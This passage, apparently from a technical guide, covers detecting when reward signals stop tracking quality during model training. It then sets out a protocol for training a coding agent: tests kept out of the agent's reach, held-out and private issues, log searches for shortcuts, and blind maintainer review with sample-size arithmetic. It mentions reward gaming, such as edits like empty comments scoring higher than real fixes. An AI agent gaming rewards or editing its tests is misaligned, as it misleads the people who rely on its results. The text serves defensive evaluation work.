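Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires, so when the gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning the rubric. In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three reference models' score.

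That score was based on the same rubric, however, so the signal can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it alone would have kept training the model, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one.

When a developer tracks two judges during training, the direction of their scores matters more than the size of the gap between them. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge that always scores two points too high can't make one curve rise while the other falls. But a bias can do this if it depends on something that training changes. If the second judge penalizes long answers and training makes answers longer, its score will fall even if readers are happy with the longer answers.

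### A protocol for the coding agent

Before training, the maintainers remove the official fixes from the version history and store the tests where the agent can't edit them. They then edit some sample code changes by hand to see which edits raise the reward. If adding empty comments raises it more than fixing the bug does, they correct the reward first.

| Job | Signals | When to replace them |
|---|---|---|
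| Train | Unit tests from a clean copy, and a model judge that credits documentation, style and the agent's own tests only if the change works | When a second judge rejects a growing share of what the first one newly credits |
| Select | New tests on issues kept out of training, and a judge from a different model family | After each release, or sooner if the developer has compared many versions on them |
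| Evaluate only | Private issues reported after the model's training data ends, blind review by maintainers, and a log search for shortcuts | As soon as a result influences training or selection, or the issues become public |

The developer checks the selection signals every 25 training steps and stops training if they fall twice in a row while the training score rises. The developer then picks one version from a small number of candidates and records how many there were.

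For the final evaluation, the maintainers read 100 randomly chosen passing changes and 50 failing ones from each of the new and old agents. The set also includes some human-written changes that the project has already accepted, and the maintainers don't know who wrote each change. At fifteen minutes each, the agents' 300 changes take 75 hours to read. With the figures from the earlier sampling example, each agent's acceptance rate has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5.2 points. The review could therefore miss a decline of less than ten points, and maintainers who care about smaller declines need to read more changes.

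If the pass rate rises but the acceptance rate does not, the maintainers' reasons for rejection show which requirement the reward does not cover. The developer can add that requirement to the training rubric for the next version. The review has then influenced training, so the next evaluation needs new issues and, if possible, a maintainer who did not help write the new criteria.
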